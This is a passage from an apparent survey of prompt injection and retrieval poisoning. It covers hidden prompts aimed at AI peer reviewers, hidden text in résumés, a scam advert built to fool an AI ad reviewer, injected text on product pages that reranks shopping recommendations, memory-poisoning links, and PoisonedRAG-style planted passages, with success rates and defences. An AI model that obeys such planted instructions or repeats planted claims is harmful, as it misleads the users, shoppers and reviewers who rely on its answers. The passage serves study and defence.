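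Readers found hidden prompts in arXiv papers in June 2025, according to *Publish to Perish*, and the Guardian reported the discovery on 13 July. The prompts, in white or very small type, instructed any AI reviewer to write only a positive review, or not to mention weaknesses. Keuper calls Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) the first systematic analysis of them.

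Authors did try this, but that doesn't show it ever got a paper accepted, and Lin didn't investigate how often the attempts succeeded. In Lin's own trial, the hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. Asking an AI to find a paper's faults may therefore give a reviewer a useful answer even when asking for a score wouldn't.

Keuper reports that some commentators saw the hidden prompts as "self-defense". On this view, the prompts work only against reviewers who are already breaking the rules, because a reviewer who reads the paper properly never sees them. Most conferences forbade reviewers to paste a paper into a chatbot and submit the result, but reviewers did it anyway. Sahoo and colleagues cite an estimate by Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text, that AI wrote 21% of the reviews at ICLR.

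This defence would be more convincing if the prompts had been designed to expose such reviewers. An author who wanted only to catch them could have hidden a request for some unusual phrase, which would mark the review as AI-written without changing the score. Conference organisers could do the same with every paper they send out. A request for praise gives the author an advantage over others competing for the same places, without helping to identify the reviewer.

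The rules have since become stricter for authors and, in one case, looser for reviewers. Li and colleagues report that ICLR's 2026 policy classes hidden instructions to AI models as research misconduct. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* states that most conferences now forbid them and reject a paper without review if they find one. But one of the two 2026 policies at ICML, another large machine-learning conference, lets reviewers use AI models that protect the confidentiality of papers. Where reviewers have that permission, an author can no longer claim that a hidden prompt affects only reviewers who break the rules.

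### Job applications

The best real-world evidence comes from hiring. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. They used a program to find text that was very small, nearly the same colour as the background or otherwise invisible. GPT-5 then judged whether each hidden passage was an attempt to manipulate the screening or a formatting accident.

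The method flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, which isn't quite right because their own checks suggest that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms. They found no hidden text in 100 résumés that two separate detectors had cleared, but that sample is too small to rule out a further 1% or 2% that both had missed. About 1% is a reasonable estimate, though the true share could be somewhat higher or lower.

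More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction. Instead, the applicants hid lists of skills, extra work experience or requirements copied from the job advert. Such material appears in résumés from as early as 2019, before screening with language models was common, and probably targeted older software that counted keywords. Stricter definitions of prompt injection require the text to override an instruction, which a hidden list of skills doesn't do. Zhang and colleagues count it as prompt injection and call it "data injection".

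Explicit instructions were much rarer, appearing in roughly 140 résumés, or seven in every 10,000, based on the paper's percentages and counts. About 60% of these combined several techniques, such as telling the model to disregard its instructions and adding a fake sign that the applicant had already passed. Zhang and colleagues found no machine-optimised strings like those JudgeDeceiver uses.

Applicants may have good reason to hide keywords rather than instructions. Many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, then match those fields against the job. A hidden skill is included in that comparison, but a sentence telling the system to hire someone fits none of the fields and may never reach the judge.

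In the larger of the two sets of résumés, the share with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of detection caused the fall, but they didn't test either explanation. In the other set, the estimated number of résumés with hidden text kept growing because more people were applying.

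The study doesn't show whether any of this helped an applicant, because the data didn't include hiring decisions and the researchers chose not to test attacks on live systems. Only laboratory tests address that question. *ResumeShield* tests nine ways of hiding text and counts an attack as successful only if it changes the outcome of the screening, which is a better measure than whether the hidden text reached the model.

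### The scam advert

In December 2025, Unit 42 reported an attack on an AI judge that approves or rejects adverts. The attack was in a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI reviewer that the advert was acceptable. These included claims that a compliance team had already checked it, and the word "approved" appeared repeatedly.

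The attackers seem to have expected most of their attempts to fail. They used several methods, which they numbered in the code. They shrank some text to zero size, moved some off the edge of the screen and repeated the message in several languages. A script decoded another copy after a delay, so that a scanner checking only the original page would miss it. Another attempt imitated the structured data that a checking program might produce, with a field that marked the advert as approved.

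Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of an AI advert reviewer, but the page documents only an attempt, and Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a system in use.

Hidden text in a scam advert is closer to a jailbreak than a hidden line in a résumé is, because rules against scam adverts exist to protect people from harm.

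## How can injected text change what an AI recommends or ranks first?

When someone asks an AI for the best coffee machine, the model reads pages that sellers wrote. Text on one of those pages can move the seller's product up the list or push a rival product off it. How well this works depends on the model and on whether the search before the answer still retrieves the altered page.

### Two places where a model sets an order

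A shopping assistant can't fit a whole catalogue into a model's context window, so it narrows the choice in stages. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a typical version. A retriever (a search program) compares every product page with the shopper's question and picks ten. A reranker orders those ten and passes on the top five. A generator, the model that writes the answer, reads those five and recommends three products.

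Language models can set the order at the last two stages, reranking and generation. Many rerankers are now language models that take the question and candidate pages and return the pages in order of relevance. The shopper never sees that list. The generator then determines which products the answer mentions and which it mentions first.

In both cases, the seller's page is part of the model's input. It shares a context window with the rivals' pages, so a sentence on it addressed to the model can also affect how the model treats those pages. Only one product can rank first, whereas an AI judge scoring applicants could give all of them high scores.

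Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, put the attacker's aim into a formula. If there are *n* products, the first one the answer mentions scores *n*, the second scores *n* − 1 and so on, and a product the answer leaves out scores 0. The attacker adds a text *a* to the page *d* of the product they want to promote:

> Maximise the average score of the product when a ⊕ d replaces d

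The average is over many answers, because the same question can produce a different order each time. All the other pages stay the same.

As with a skewed score, you can't detect the attack from the result alone. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that a shopper doesn't know what the right order would have been and would need the unaltered pages to find out.

### Ten coffee machines that don't exist

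*Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (Kumar and Lakkaraju, 2024) reports one of the first experiments. The researchers gave Llama-2 the details of ten fictitious coffee machines and asked for an affordable one. The model almost never recommended the ColdBrew Master, which cost $199.

Kumar and Lakkaraju added a string of tokens to the ColdBrew Master's description and, as in JudgeDeceiver, had a program search for tokens that would make the model list that machine first. The machine reached the top of the list within 100 rounds. They let the program run for 2,000 rounds, and the final string, which looked like gibberish, put the machine first in most of the 200 answers they tested it on.

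Until then, the ten machines had always been listed in the same order. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled them, the string improved the ColdBrew Master's rank in only about 40% of the answers and made no difference in nearly all the rest. For a second machine, an $89 model that usually ranked second without any help, the string now lowered its rank about as often as it raised it. Shuffling the list while searching for the strings made them work more reliably for both machines. Sellers can't control the order in which a search tool lists competing products, so the results with shuffling are more realistic.

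### Real product pages

Pfrommer and colleagues used manufacturers' web pages for 50 kinds of product, with eight brands of each. They first looked at how models rank products without an attack. To separate the brand's influence from the page's, they had a model rewrite each page to describe a rival's product, then tried the different combinations of brand and page.

GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B relied heavily on the product's name, and the page's content made little difference to GPT-4 Turbo. All the models tended to favour products that came early in the input.

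The researchers then tried to promote the lowest-ranked product of each kind. A second model wrote some text for the top of the product's page, saw how the ranking changed, and revised the text over several rounds. They had adapted this method from jailbreak research. The table shows how many places the product gained on average, and how much of the distance to first place that covered:

| Model | Places gained | Share of the distance to first place |
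|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.0 | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.0 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.1 | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.4 | 58% |
| Sonar Large Online | 2.9 | 54% |

A better product description hardly changed where GPT-4 Turbo ranked the product, but injected text on the same page raised it five places. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions makes it sensitive to any text that looks like an instruction, wherever it appears.

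Sonar Large Online was a web-connected model from Perplexity, an AI search company. The researchers put the altered pages on their own server, repeated the injected text 15 times in each, and gave Sonar the addresses. The attack worked on Sonar even though they had developed the texts against GPT-4 Turbo and couldn't see Sonar's workings, but Sonar didn't have to find the pages itself.

### Does the altered page still reach the model?

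Both experiments handed the altered page to the model. In a real search, adding text to a page can also change whether the retriever picks it. Yin and colleagues tested this with product data from Amazon. They attacked products that the reranker had put tenth out of ten and counted how often each one made it into the final three recommendations. The figures are averages over two kinds of retriever:

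| Attack | Page sure to be retrieved | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's string search | 1% | 1% |
| Plain instruction to override the task | 44% | 15% |
| Pfrommer and colleagues' method | 57% | 40% |
| CORE, in the style of a review | 55% | 47% |
| CORE, in the style of reasoning | 50% | 54% |

CORE, a 2026 method, has a model rewrite the injected text over several rounds, as Pfrommer and colleagues' method does. The plain instruction lost the most because it made the page a poorer match for the question, so the retriever dropped the page about 40% of the time. The reasoning version of CORE did better in the full pipeline because its text repeated the shopper's question, which helped the retriever find the page.

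Yin and colleagues correctly conclude that attacks like Kumar and Lakkaraju's fail before they reach the generator. They fail mainly because of the reranker, not the retriever, since the attack hardly ever worked even when the product was certain to be retrieved. The program had tuned the string to change the generator's answer, and the string had little effect on the reranker, which left the product out of the top five 95% of the time.

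The test used Qwen3-8B as both the reranker and the generator. The researchers chose this small open model partly because it is easy to attack, so rates for the leading models are probably lower than the 40% to 54% measured here.

### Attacks on live search engines

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) attacked products in public use. They set up 50 pages about made-up cameras, books and news outlets. Some pages contained an instruction, in white one-point type, for the model to mention only that page's product. They then asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to look at the pages and recommend something.

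Bing Copilot normally recommended both of two similar invented cameras. When one camera's page contained an injection, Copilot recommended that camera about 2.5 times as often as the other. Copilot already recommended the attacker's camera as often as it could, so the whole difference came from recommending the rival less often.

In a harder test, an invented camera competed with real ones from famous brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Copilot recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time without an injection and 59.4% of the time with an injected line that shoppers couldn't see. It recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time.

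The questions named the researchers' website, which an ordinary shopper wouldn't do. As a partial check, Nestaas and colleagues added a footnote to their lab's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the lab. In ordinary searches, Bing Copilot and Perplexity then often failed to cite the lab's main website, even though it was the top search result.

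The injected text didn't have to be on the page it promoted. In one test, a separate page contained an instruction to cite only an invented newspaper, the *Nachmittag Post*. This worked on Bing at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for direct attacks. But in 80% of the successful cases, the answer didn't mention the page that contained the injection, so a seller who used this method could plausibly deny it. The attack worked best when that page came last in the search results, whereas site owners normally compete to come first.

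Nestaas and colleagues got similar results with plugins, add-on tools that a chatbot chooses by reading their descriptions. An attack made a plugin up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as a comparable one. Wildly exaggerated claims worked even without any instruction to the model.

### What happens when every seller attacks

If an injection helps one seller, its rivals have a reason to copy it. Nestaas and colleagues tested this with four competing products, varying how many of their pages contained an injection. A seller that wasn't attacking could raise its recommendation rate by joining in, no matter how many others already were. But as more sellers attacked, the models' recommendation rates for all the products fell below what they were with no attacks.

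This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but they all end up worse off than if none had attacked. The total can shrink because a model doesn't have to recommend anything. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model available through Perplexity, often recommended nothing when its input contained several attacks. In the plugin test, Claude went back to a neutral news source or chose none.

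Shoppers lose as well, because they get either no advice or advice that reflects who wrote the best injection. However, sellers face this dilemma only as long as injections give them an advantage. A model that ignored injections would remove the reason to use them, and one that penalized them would also give sellers a reason to avoid them.

### Models that punish the attacker

Some newer models do seem to punish injections. Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave seven models 40 documents about wireless earbuds from nine brands and asked for a ranking. The target was a pair from Edifier, a lesser-known brand that four of the documents covered. Paeng changed one of the four and counted how often the earbuds came first or second:

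| Model | No change | Injection | Persuasion only | Both, in a longer document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 40% | 24% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% | 37% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% | 70% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% | 66% | 0% |

The injection helped Edifier with GPT-4o-mini and three newer OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, but hurt it badly with Claude Sonnet and Opus. The Claude models never refused the task but ranked other brands higher, so a shopper would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

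Paeng attributes the drop to Anthropic's safety training, which may have taught the models to treat anything near an injection as unsafe. That is plausible, but Haiku had the same general kind of training and its rate for Edifier didn't drop. The "persuasion only" column also suggests that these models can be manipulated without an injected instruction. That version used only an emotional story, hints that the product was new and a claim to be number one, and it raised Sonnet's rate from 26% to 70%.

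Paeng's more surprising claim is that one injected document harms a brand's other, honest documents. When Paeng replaced the injected document with a review of another brand, Opus put the Edifier earbuds in its top two 28% of the time. With the injected document, the rate was 8%, so for Opus the document hurt Edifier more than leaving it out did. For Sonnet, both rates were 8%, so the injection may only have cancelled the benefit of the document that contained it. The evidence that a whole brand suffers therefore comes mainly from Opus. With the longer document, Opus's rate also fell by 34 percentage points for Apple's earbuds and by 14 for Samsung's, though with 50 trials the 14-point fall could be chance.

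If the effect is real, it suggests a different attack, in which a company plants an injection in a document about a rival's product so that the model penalises that product. Nestaas and colleagues mention an older version, in which a company uses banned search tricks on a competitor's behalf in the hope that the search engine will penalise the competitor. Paeng raises the possibility but hasn't shown that it would work on a real product. In Paeng's test, all 40 documents went straight into the context window, so the altered one didn't have to be retrieved by a search first.

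### Preferences planted in an assistant's memory

A seller who plants an injection on a web page needs the assistant to retrieve that page for every new question. But many assistants now keep a memory between conversations, and injected text saved there may influence later answers without the page being retrieved again.

In the October 2025 post that Willison quoted, OpenAI's Dane Stuckey warned of attackers biasing an agent's shopping advice. He also called prompt injection an unsolved security problem there, according to Fortune (2025). Four months later, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to bias AI recommendations through memory, and called the practice "AI recommendation poisoning".

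The injection typically starts with a button on a company's web page that offers to summarise the page with AI. The button links to an assistant such as Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude, and the link's web address contains a prompt that is already filled in when the assistant opens. The prompt asks for a summary, but it also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or as the best choice in its field. If the assistant saves that note, it can return to the assistant's context window weeks later, when the user asks which product to buy.

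Training a model to rank instructions by source would do little to stop the first step, because the prompt arrives as the user's own message, under a genuine user marker, although a company wrote it. The model may later trust the saved note for a similar reason. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Devil is in the Context* that a rule stored in memory may come back as trusted guidance even if it came from an untrusted source.

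Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were meant to save whole paragraphs of marketing copy. Free software for making such buttons was advertised as a growth hack.

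Microsoft didn't show that any of this changed a later recommendation. Its main example, a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier after clicking such a button, is imaginary. Its demonstration covers only the first half of the attack, in which a fictional website appears in an assistant's saved memories. The company doesn't report how many people clicked the real links or how many memories the assistants saved. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer occurred in Copilot. The report is good evidence that ordinary companies are attempting this, but it offers little evidence on whether it works.

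### Rewriting a page so that AI answers cite it

Most companies that want to appear in AI answers try a less devious method called generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means rewriting a page's visible content so that AI systems are more likely to use and cite it. The name is modelled on search engine optimisation, the business of getting pages to rank well in ordinary search.

One reason for the interest is that people click less when an AI has already answered their question. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches. Only 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked on one of its sources, while 15% clicked on an ordinary result when there was no summary.

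GEO consultants often recommend adding an FAQ, a summary box, author details or structured data (labels that software can read). Chen and Koudas (2026) checked this advice in *What Drives AI Citations?* against 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the answers over 90 days in each of two markets, the larger being US home internet.

When Chen and Koudas compared pages from the same website, none of the recommended features had a statistically significant effect on citations. Across websites, pages with a list of questions got 18% more citations than pages without one, and pages with a summary box got 21% more, but these features are more common on websites that AI systems cite often for other reasons.

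Pages that more closely matched the questions people asked did have more citations. Within a website, a page whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) closer to the questions had about 15% more citations. But everything the researchers measured about a page explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within a website, while which pages its search retrieved explained 32%. ChatGPT never cited a page that its search hadn't found. These are associations, so they don't prove that rewriting a paragraph would bring in more citations.

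ChatGPT also named brands from memory, with no page to support 46% of its brand mentions. In separate experiments, changing the brand names on products with identical facts changed how the model ranked them. Pfrommer and colleagues had found the same preference for familiar names in 2024. A small company can do little about this preference by editing its website.

An AI can cite a page that didn't shape its answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) estimated how much of each answer came from the pages it cited. On average, a cited page had more than four times as much influence on ChatGPT's answers as on Google's or Perplexity's. The most influential quarter of pages averaged 1,943 words and the least influential quarter 170, though according to the paper, this doesn't mean that longer is always better.

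### Where search companies draw the line

A hidden instruction and a well-written page may both succeed by matching the shopper's question. Nestaas and colleagues found that when an injected claim echoed the wording of the request, the attacker's camera was the only one in the answer 36% of the time, compared with 0% to 9% when it did not. The main difference is that an injection instructs the model what to conclude instead of giving it facts about the product, as an honest page does.

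Many pages fall somewhere between ordinary search optimisation and manipulation. A shop can claim in plain view to sell the best and cheapest phones, using the exact words customers search for, whether or not this is true. Nestaas and colleagues point out that ordinary search optimisation encourages sellers to match their customers' wording, and that a search company would have to check whether the claim is true before calling it manipulation.

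Bing's guidelines now treat GEO and prompt injection separately. Microsoft first banned prompt injection on web pages in mid-2024, with demotion or removal from Bing as the penalty, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024). Search Engine Journal reports that the guidelines, rewritten in February 2026, now name GEO as a way to make content eligible for AI answers, but don't promise a citation. They advise website owners to keep each page to one topic, state facts directly and put important information near the top. Prompt injection has its own section among the forbidden practices, and sites that use it may also become less eligible for use in AI answers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)*.

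However, the new guidelines aren't entirely consistent. Their rule against "artificially engineered language" covers content designed to trigger citations, and the whole purpose of GEO is to win citations. Bing presumably means text that is useless to human readers, but website owners have to guess which text Bing would count as useless.

Google counts any attempt to manipulate the AI-generated responses in its search results as spam. PPC Land (2026) dates this wording to 15 May 2026 and describes it as a clarification of existing rules. Google also bans hidden text aimed at search engines, such as white text on a white background or text with a font size of zero. That rule would cover a hidden injection whether or not any model followed it. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

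These penalties only matter to companies that depend on search traffic. They are less of a deterrent to emailing customers a link that opens an assistant with an instruction to remember a brand, because the link reaches customers without going through a search engine.

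## How can a planted document change an answer built from retrieved sources?

A planted document changes an answer if the system retrieves it for the user's question and the model relies on it. A false statement can be enough, even without an instruction, especially when few other documents address the question.

### From a stored page to an answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot built on Wikipedia who runs OpenAI. A basic RAG system produces the answer in six steps, and an attacker can influence most of them.

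1. Before anyone asks a question, the developer collects documents and splits them into passages. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, cut a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia into pieces of 100 words, which gave them 21,015,324 passages. An attacker can edit a page, publish a new one or, as an insider, add a file to a company's store. A short text suits the attacker because the false claim and the words that match the question are likely to stay in one passage.
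2. A small model called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The attacker can't change the encoder but can choose wording that brings the passage's embedding close to the question's.
3. When the question arrives, the system turns it into an embedding too and calculates its similarity to each passage.
4. The system keeps the *k* most similar passages, often five. By planting several passages, an attacker can take several of those places and leave fewer for honest sources.
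5. Some systems first retrieve a longer list and have a reranker choose the final few. The reranker reads each candidate together with the question, so it can notice a poor match that the embeddings missed.
6. The application puts the chosen passages into the prompt with the question, and the model writes the answer. Only at this point does the planted text reach the model.

One common measure of similarity in step 3 is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. If *f* is the encoder for questions and *g* the encoder for passages, the similarity of question *q* and passage *d* is:

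> s(q, d) = f(q) · g(d)

*InceptionRAG* (2026) describes a realistic attacker as someone who can add a few documents but can't change or delete existing ones, and who can use the model only through its public interface. On the open web, the attacker may not need a website. In a study covered by Antipov (2026) in a Russian-language news report, *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit*, short comments on sites such as Reddit swayed AI search.

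### The two conditions

Zou and colleagues derived two conditions for a planted passage *P* that should make a system give the false answer *R* to a question *Q*:

> Retrieval: P is among the k passages retrieved for Q
>
> Generation: the model answers R when P is its only source

The conditions can conflict because a passage that merely repeats the question matches it almost perfectly but contains no false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts, *P = S ⊕ I*, where *S* gets the passage retrieved and *I* changes the answer. In the simpler version of the attack, *S* is the question, word for word. GPT-4 wrote *I*, about 30 words presenting the false answer as fact. If a model given only that text didn't produce the false answer, GPT-4 wrote a new one. Each text took about two attempts.

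For the question about OpenAI, the false answer was Tim Cook, and the passage described him joining the company as chief executive in 2024.

The researchers also tested the two parts separately on Natural Questions (NQ), a standard set of factual questions. When they planted only copies of the question, the system retrieved all of them but gave the false answer 3% of the time. When they planted only the false text, the system retrieved about half of the planted texts and gave the false answer 69% of the time. With both parts together, it retrieved 96% of the planted texts and gave the false answer 97% of the time.

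### PoisonedRAG's results

The 97% comes from the main experiment, in which the researchers tested PaLM 2, then one of Google's leading models, after adding five passages for each of 100 questions to a database of 2,681,468 passages. On two other question sets, the success rate was 99% for HotpotQA, with a database of 5.2 million passages, and 91% for MS-MARCO, with 8.8 million. Before the attack, the system had answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

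The size of the database gave little protection because a planted passage only has to rank above the passages closest to the question. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 unrelated questions, the system retrieved the planted passages for only 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. A developer who tested the system with ordinary questions would probably not have noticed the attack.

The researchers tried four defences:

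- Rewording the user's question before the search lowered the success rate on NQ from 97% to 87%.
- Removing duplicate passages made no difference, because GPT-4 had worded each one differently.
- Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text looks to a language model, caught most planted passages only if it also rejected a large share of the clean ones.
- Retrieving 50 passages instead of five left the success rate on HotpotQA at 41%, though planted passages now made up only about a tenth of what the model read.

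### One, two or three planted passages

Zou and colleagues also fixed the number of planted passages among the five that the model received. The table shows how often it then gave the attacker's answer:

| Planted passages out of five | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |

On NQ, the second passage adds 28 percentage points and the third only eight. The attacker can't decide how many passages the system will retrieve, however, so the overall success rate is an average over the possibilities:

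> success rate = sum over j of Pr(j planted passages retrieved) × Pr(false answer, given j)

Suppose an attacker plants three passages, and the system retrieves none of them 10% of the time, one 20%, two 30% and all three 40%. These retrieval rates are invented, but the success rates used below come from the NQ column. Assuming the attack never works when no planted passage is retrieved, it succeeds about 66% of the time (0.20 × 0.48 + 0.30 × 0.76 + 0.40 × 0.84). An attacker who plants a single passage that the system retrieves 90% of the time succeeds about 43% of the time (0.90 × 0.48).

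One false passage can determine the answer nearly half the time, even when retrieved with four others, because those four often don't contain the answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that for most NQ questions, only one of the five passages retrieved without an attack was correct. A planted passage therefore usually appears alongside about one correct passage, so a success rate of 48% is close to even odds.

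### Where the early figures overstate the danger

In the main PoisonedRAG experiment, the attacker planted five passages per question and the system retrieved five, so almost everything the model read came from the attacker. The system prompt also told the model to answer from those passages. The 97% success rate mostly shows that a model will repeat a claim when it has no other source.

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when it does have other sources. They added correct passages to the NQ database in two steps and repeated 13 attacks, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. The table shows the success rates of three of the attacks:

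| Attack | Original database | More correct passages | Many more |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, a later attack with false claims | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Planted instruction, optimised for retrieval | 97% | 14% | 10% |

PoisonedRAG starts at 62% here, not 97%, probably because Google had withdrawn PaLM 2 and the researchers had to use another model.

In the middle column, PoisonedRAG still supplied about 2.4 of the five passages on average, but its success rate was only 11%. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, two planted passages gave a 76% success rate. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and marked answers differently, but it suggests that the content of the remaining passages matters at least as much as the number of planted ones.

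The larger databases are a fair model for questions about well-known facts, which thousands of web pages may state correctly. But a company's internal store may have only one document that describes how to approve a refund. The larger databases represent that case poorly, and the early figures may be roughly right for it.

Basic test systems also leave out the reranker. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, retrieved 100 candidates for each NQ question and had a reranker choose five. PoisonedRAG's success rate dropped from 73% to between 32% and 35%, depending on the reranker. The success rate of a planted instruction dropped further, from 67% to between 2% and 5%. Yang and colleagues call this protection a "free lunch" because they trained the rerankers only on honest documents.

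The researchers also attached the user's question to every candidate before reranking, which cancels the advantage PoisonedRAG gets from repeating the question. Some of the drop may come from this extra step, so a company that only installs a reranker might see a smaller drop.

Conversations are also harder to attack than single questions. Many chatbots use the earlier conversation to rewrite a user's latest message before they search, so the attacker can't predict the exact search query. Zhang and colleagues found that the attacks were less effective in this setting. The attacks also had little success against a system that searched only when the model seemed to need it.

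### Attacks that need only one document

Later attacks need fewer documents. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which plants one text per question. When GPT-4o wrote the answers, CorruptRAG's two versions succeeded on 85% and 89% of NQ questions. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 52% when it was also limited to one text.

In one version of the CorruptRAG attack, the planted document says the correct answer is out of date and the false one has replaced it. This gives the model a reason to discount any correct passages retrieved with that document. But Yang and colleagues' rerankers cut this version's success rate from 86% to between 3% and 7%.

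Yang and colleagues then designed an attack to get past the reranker. A model writes an encyclopedia-style passage that opens with the false answer and stays strictly on topic. With five such passages per question, the attack succeeded 63% of the time on NQ against one of the rerankers and Llama3-8B, a small open model. An attacker with a copy of the reranker could raise that to 72% by changing about five characters in each passage. A single such document still worked 59% of the time on NQ and 32% on MS-MARCO.

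These rates come from a weak system that answered only 37% of the NQ questions correctly before the attack, so the planted text may often have changed answers that were already wrong or missing. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested ten larger or newer models and found all of them vulnerable, although Claude resisted much better than the rest. Model makers have since replaced most of those models.

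Retrieval figures also need careful reading. *ToxicRAG* (2026), another attack that plants one document per question, counts retrieval as a success if any planted document comes up. That could include a document written for a different question, which would not help the attacker.

### Effects short of a false answer

All these success rates come from questions with a short correct answer, because such answers are easy to mark. Zou and colleagues excluded open questions, such as whether a product is worth buying. An attacker can skew the answer to an open question without making it say anything false.

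A planted passage can push out an honest source just by taking its place. If the attacker wrote three of the five retrieved passages, at most two others reach the model. This happens before the model reads anything, so even a model that ignores the planted text lacks the displaced source. Nestaas and colleagues' footnote on GitHub had a similar effect at a later stage, when the search engines often failed to cite the lab's main website.

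Planted documents can also skew an answer by being one-sided. Someone could plant five accurate reviews by satisfied customers and none by dissatisfied ones. Each review would pass a fact check, but the answer built from them would be too favourable. An attack success rate based on wrong answers would not include this attack.

Other planted texts aim to make the system reply that it doesn't know the answer. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, two simple methods worked on 85% and 87% of NQ questions with the original database, but on only 3% and 5% after the researchers added correct passages. A variant tries to block answers to every question containing a chosen word, such as a company's name. Of three methods for this, one succeeded 99% of the time on NQ and another never did.

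### Cases from live search products

In an early demonstration on a live search engine, the academic Mark Riedl jokingly put a note to Bing in white text on the white background of his profile page, and Bing began describing him as a time travel expert. Simon Willison wrote about it in April 2023 under the heading "Search index poisoning".

The Guardian later tested a commercial version of the trick on ChatGPT's search tool. Evershed (2024) reported the results on 24 December 2024 in *ChatGPT search tool vulnerable to manipulation and deception, tests show*. The newspaper made a fake website that looked like a page of camera reviews and asked ChatGPT about the camera. When hidden text told ChatGPT to assess the camera favourably, it did so, and its answer did not reflect the negative reviews visible on the same page. heise's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search* and The Star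 (2025) also describe this result.

In a test by the Guardian, hidden text could sway ChatGPT's answer even without an instruction, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions*. The Guardian had pointed ChatGPT to its own page, so the test covered how hidden text affects the answer once ChatGPT has the page, not whether ChatGPT would retrieve the page in a search.

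A BBC journalist, Thomas Germain, met both conditions in early 2026. He had received a tip that companies were changing AI answers by publishing articles on their own sites. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he explains that he wrote a post on his personal website, which gets little traffic. The post ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on an invented contest in South Dakota. AI tools repeated the ranking to people who asked.

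The effect didn't last in that form. On 25 February, a reader posted an answer from Grok, another chatbot, on the security writer Bruce Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data*. The answer still named Germain as the champion, but called him self-proclaimed and described the article as deliberately fake. By then, Grok could also retrieve other pages about the hoax.

In June 2026, Reddit users invented a story that the US vice-president, JD Vance, had bitten Donald Trump and given him rabies. Antipov (2026) reported in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* that they supported it with fake posts, screenshots and a fake website. DuckDuckGo's AI then gave users the false answer that Trump had died of rabies, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. Few people get more press coverage than Trump, but presumably hardly any of it had addressed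 whether he had rabies, so a subject's fame offers little protection when the question is new.

A more systematic test in October 2026 fits this explanation. Researchers made up a concept, so there were no honest pages about it to compete with theirs, and posted about it on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools working with the English-language web cited it within a week. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported that the researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect.

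Falsehoods are less likely to change an answer when journalists have already covered them. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sources. They wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

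Most of these cases are single demonstrations published because they worked, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed. Together they suggest that it is easy to plant a claim on a topic with little or no other coverage but hard to overturn a well-documented fact.

### Is a planted false claim a prompt injection?

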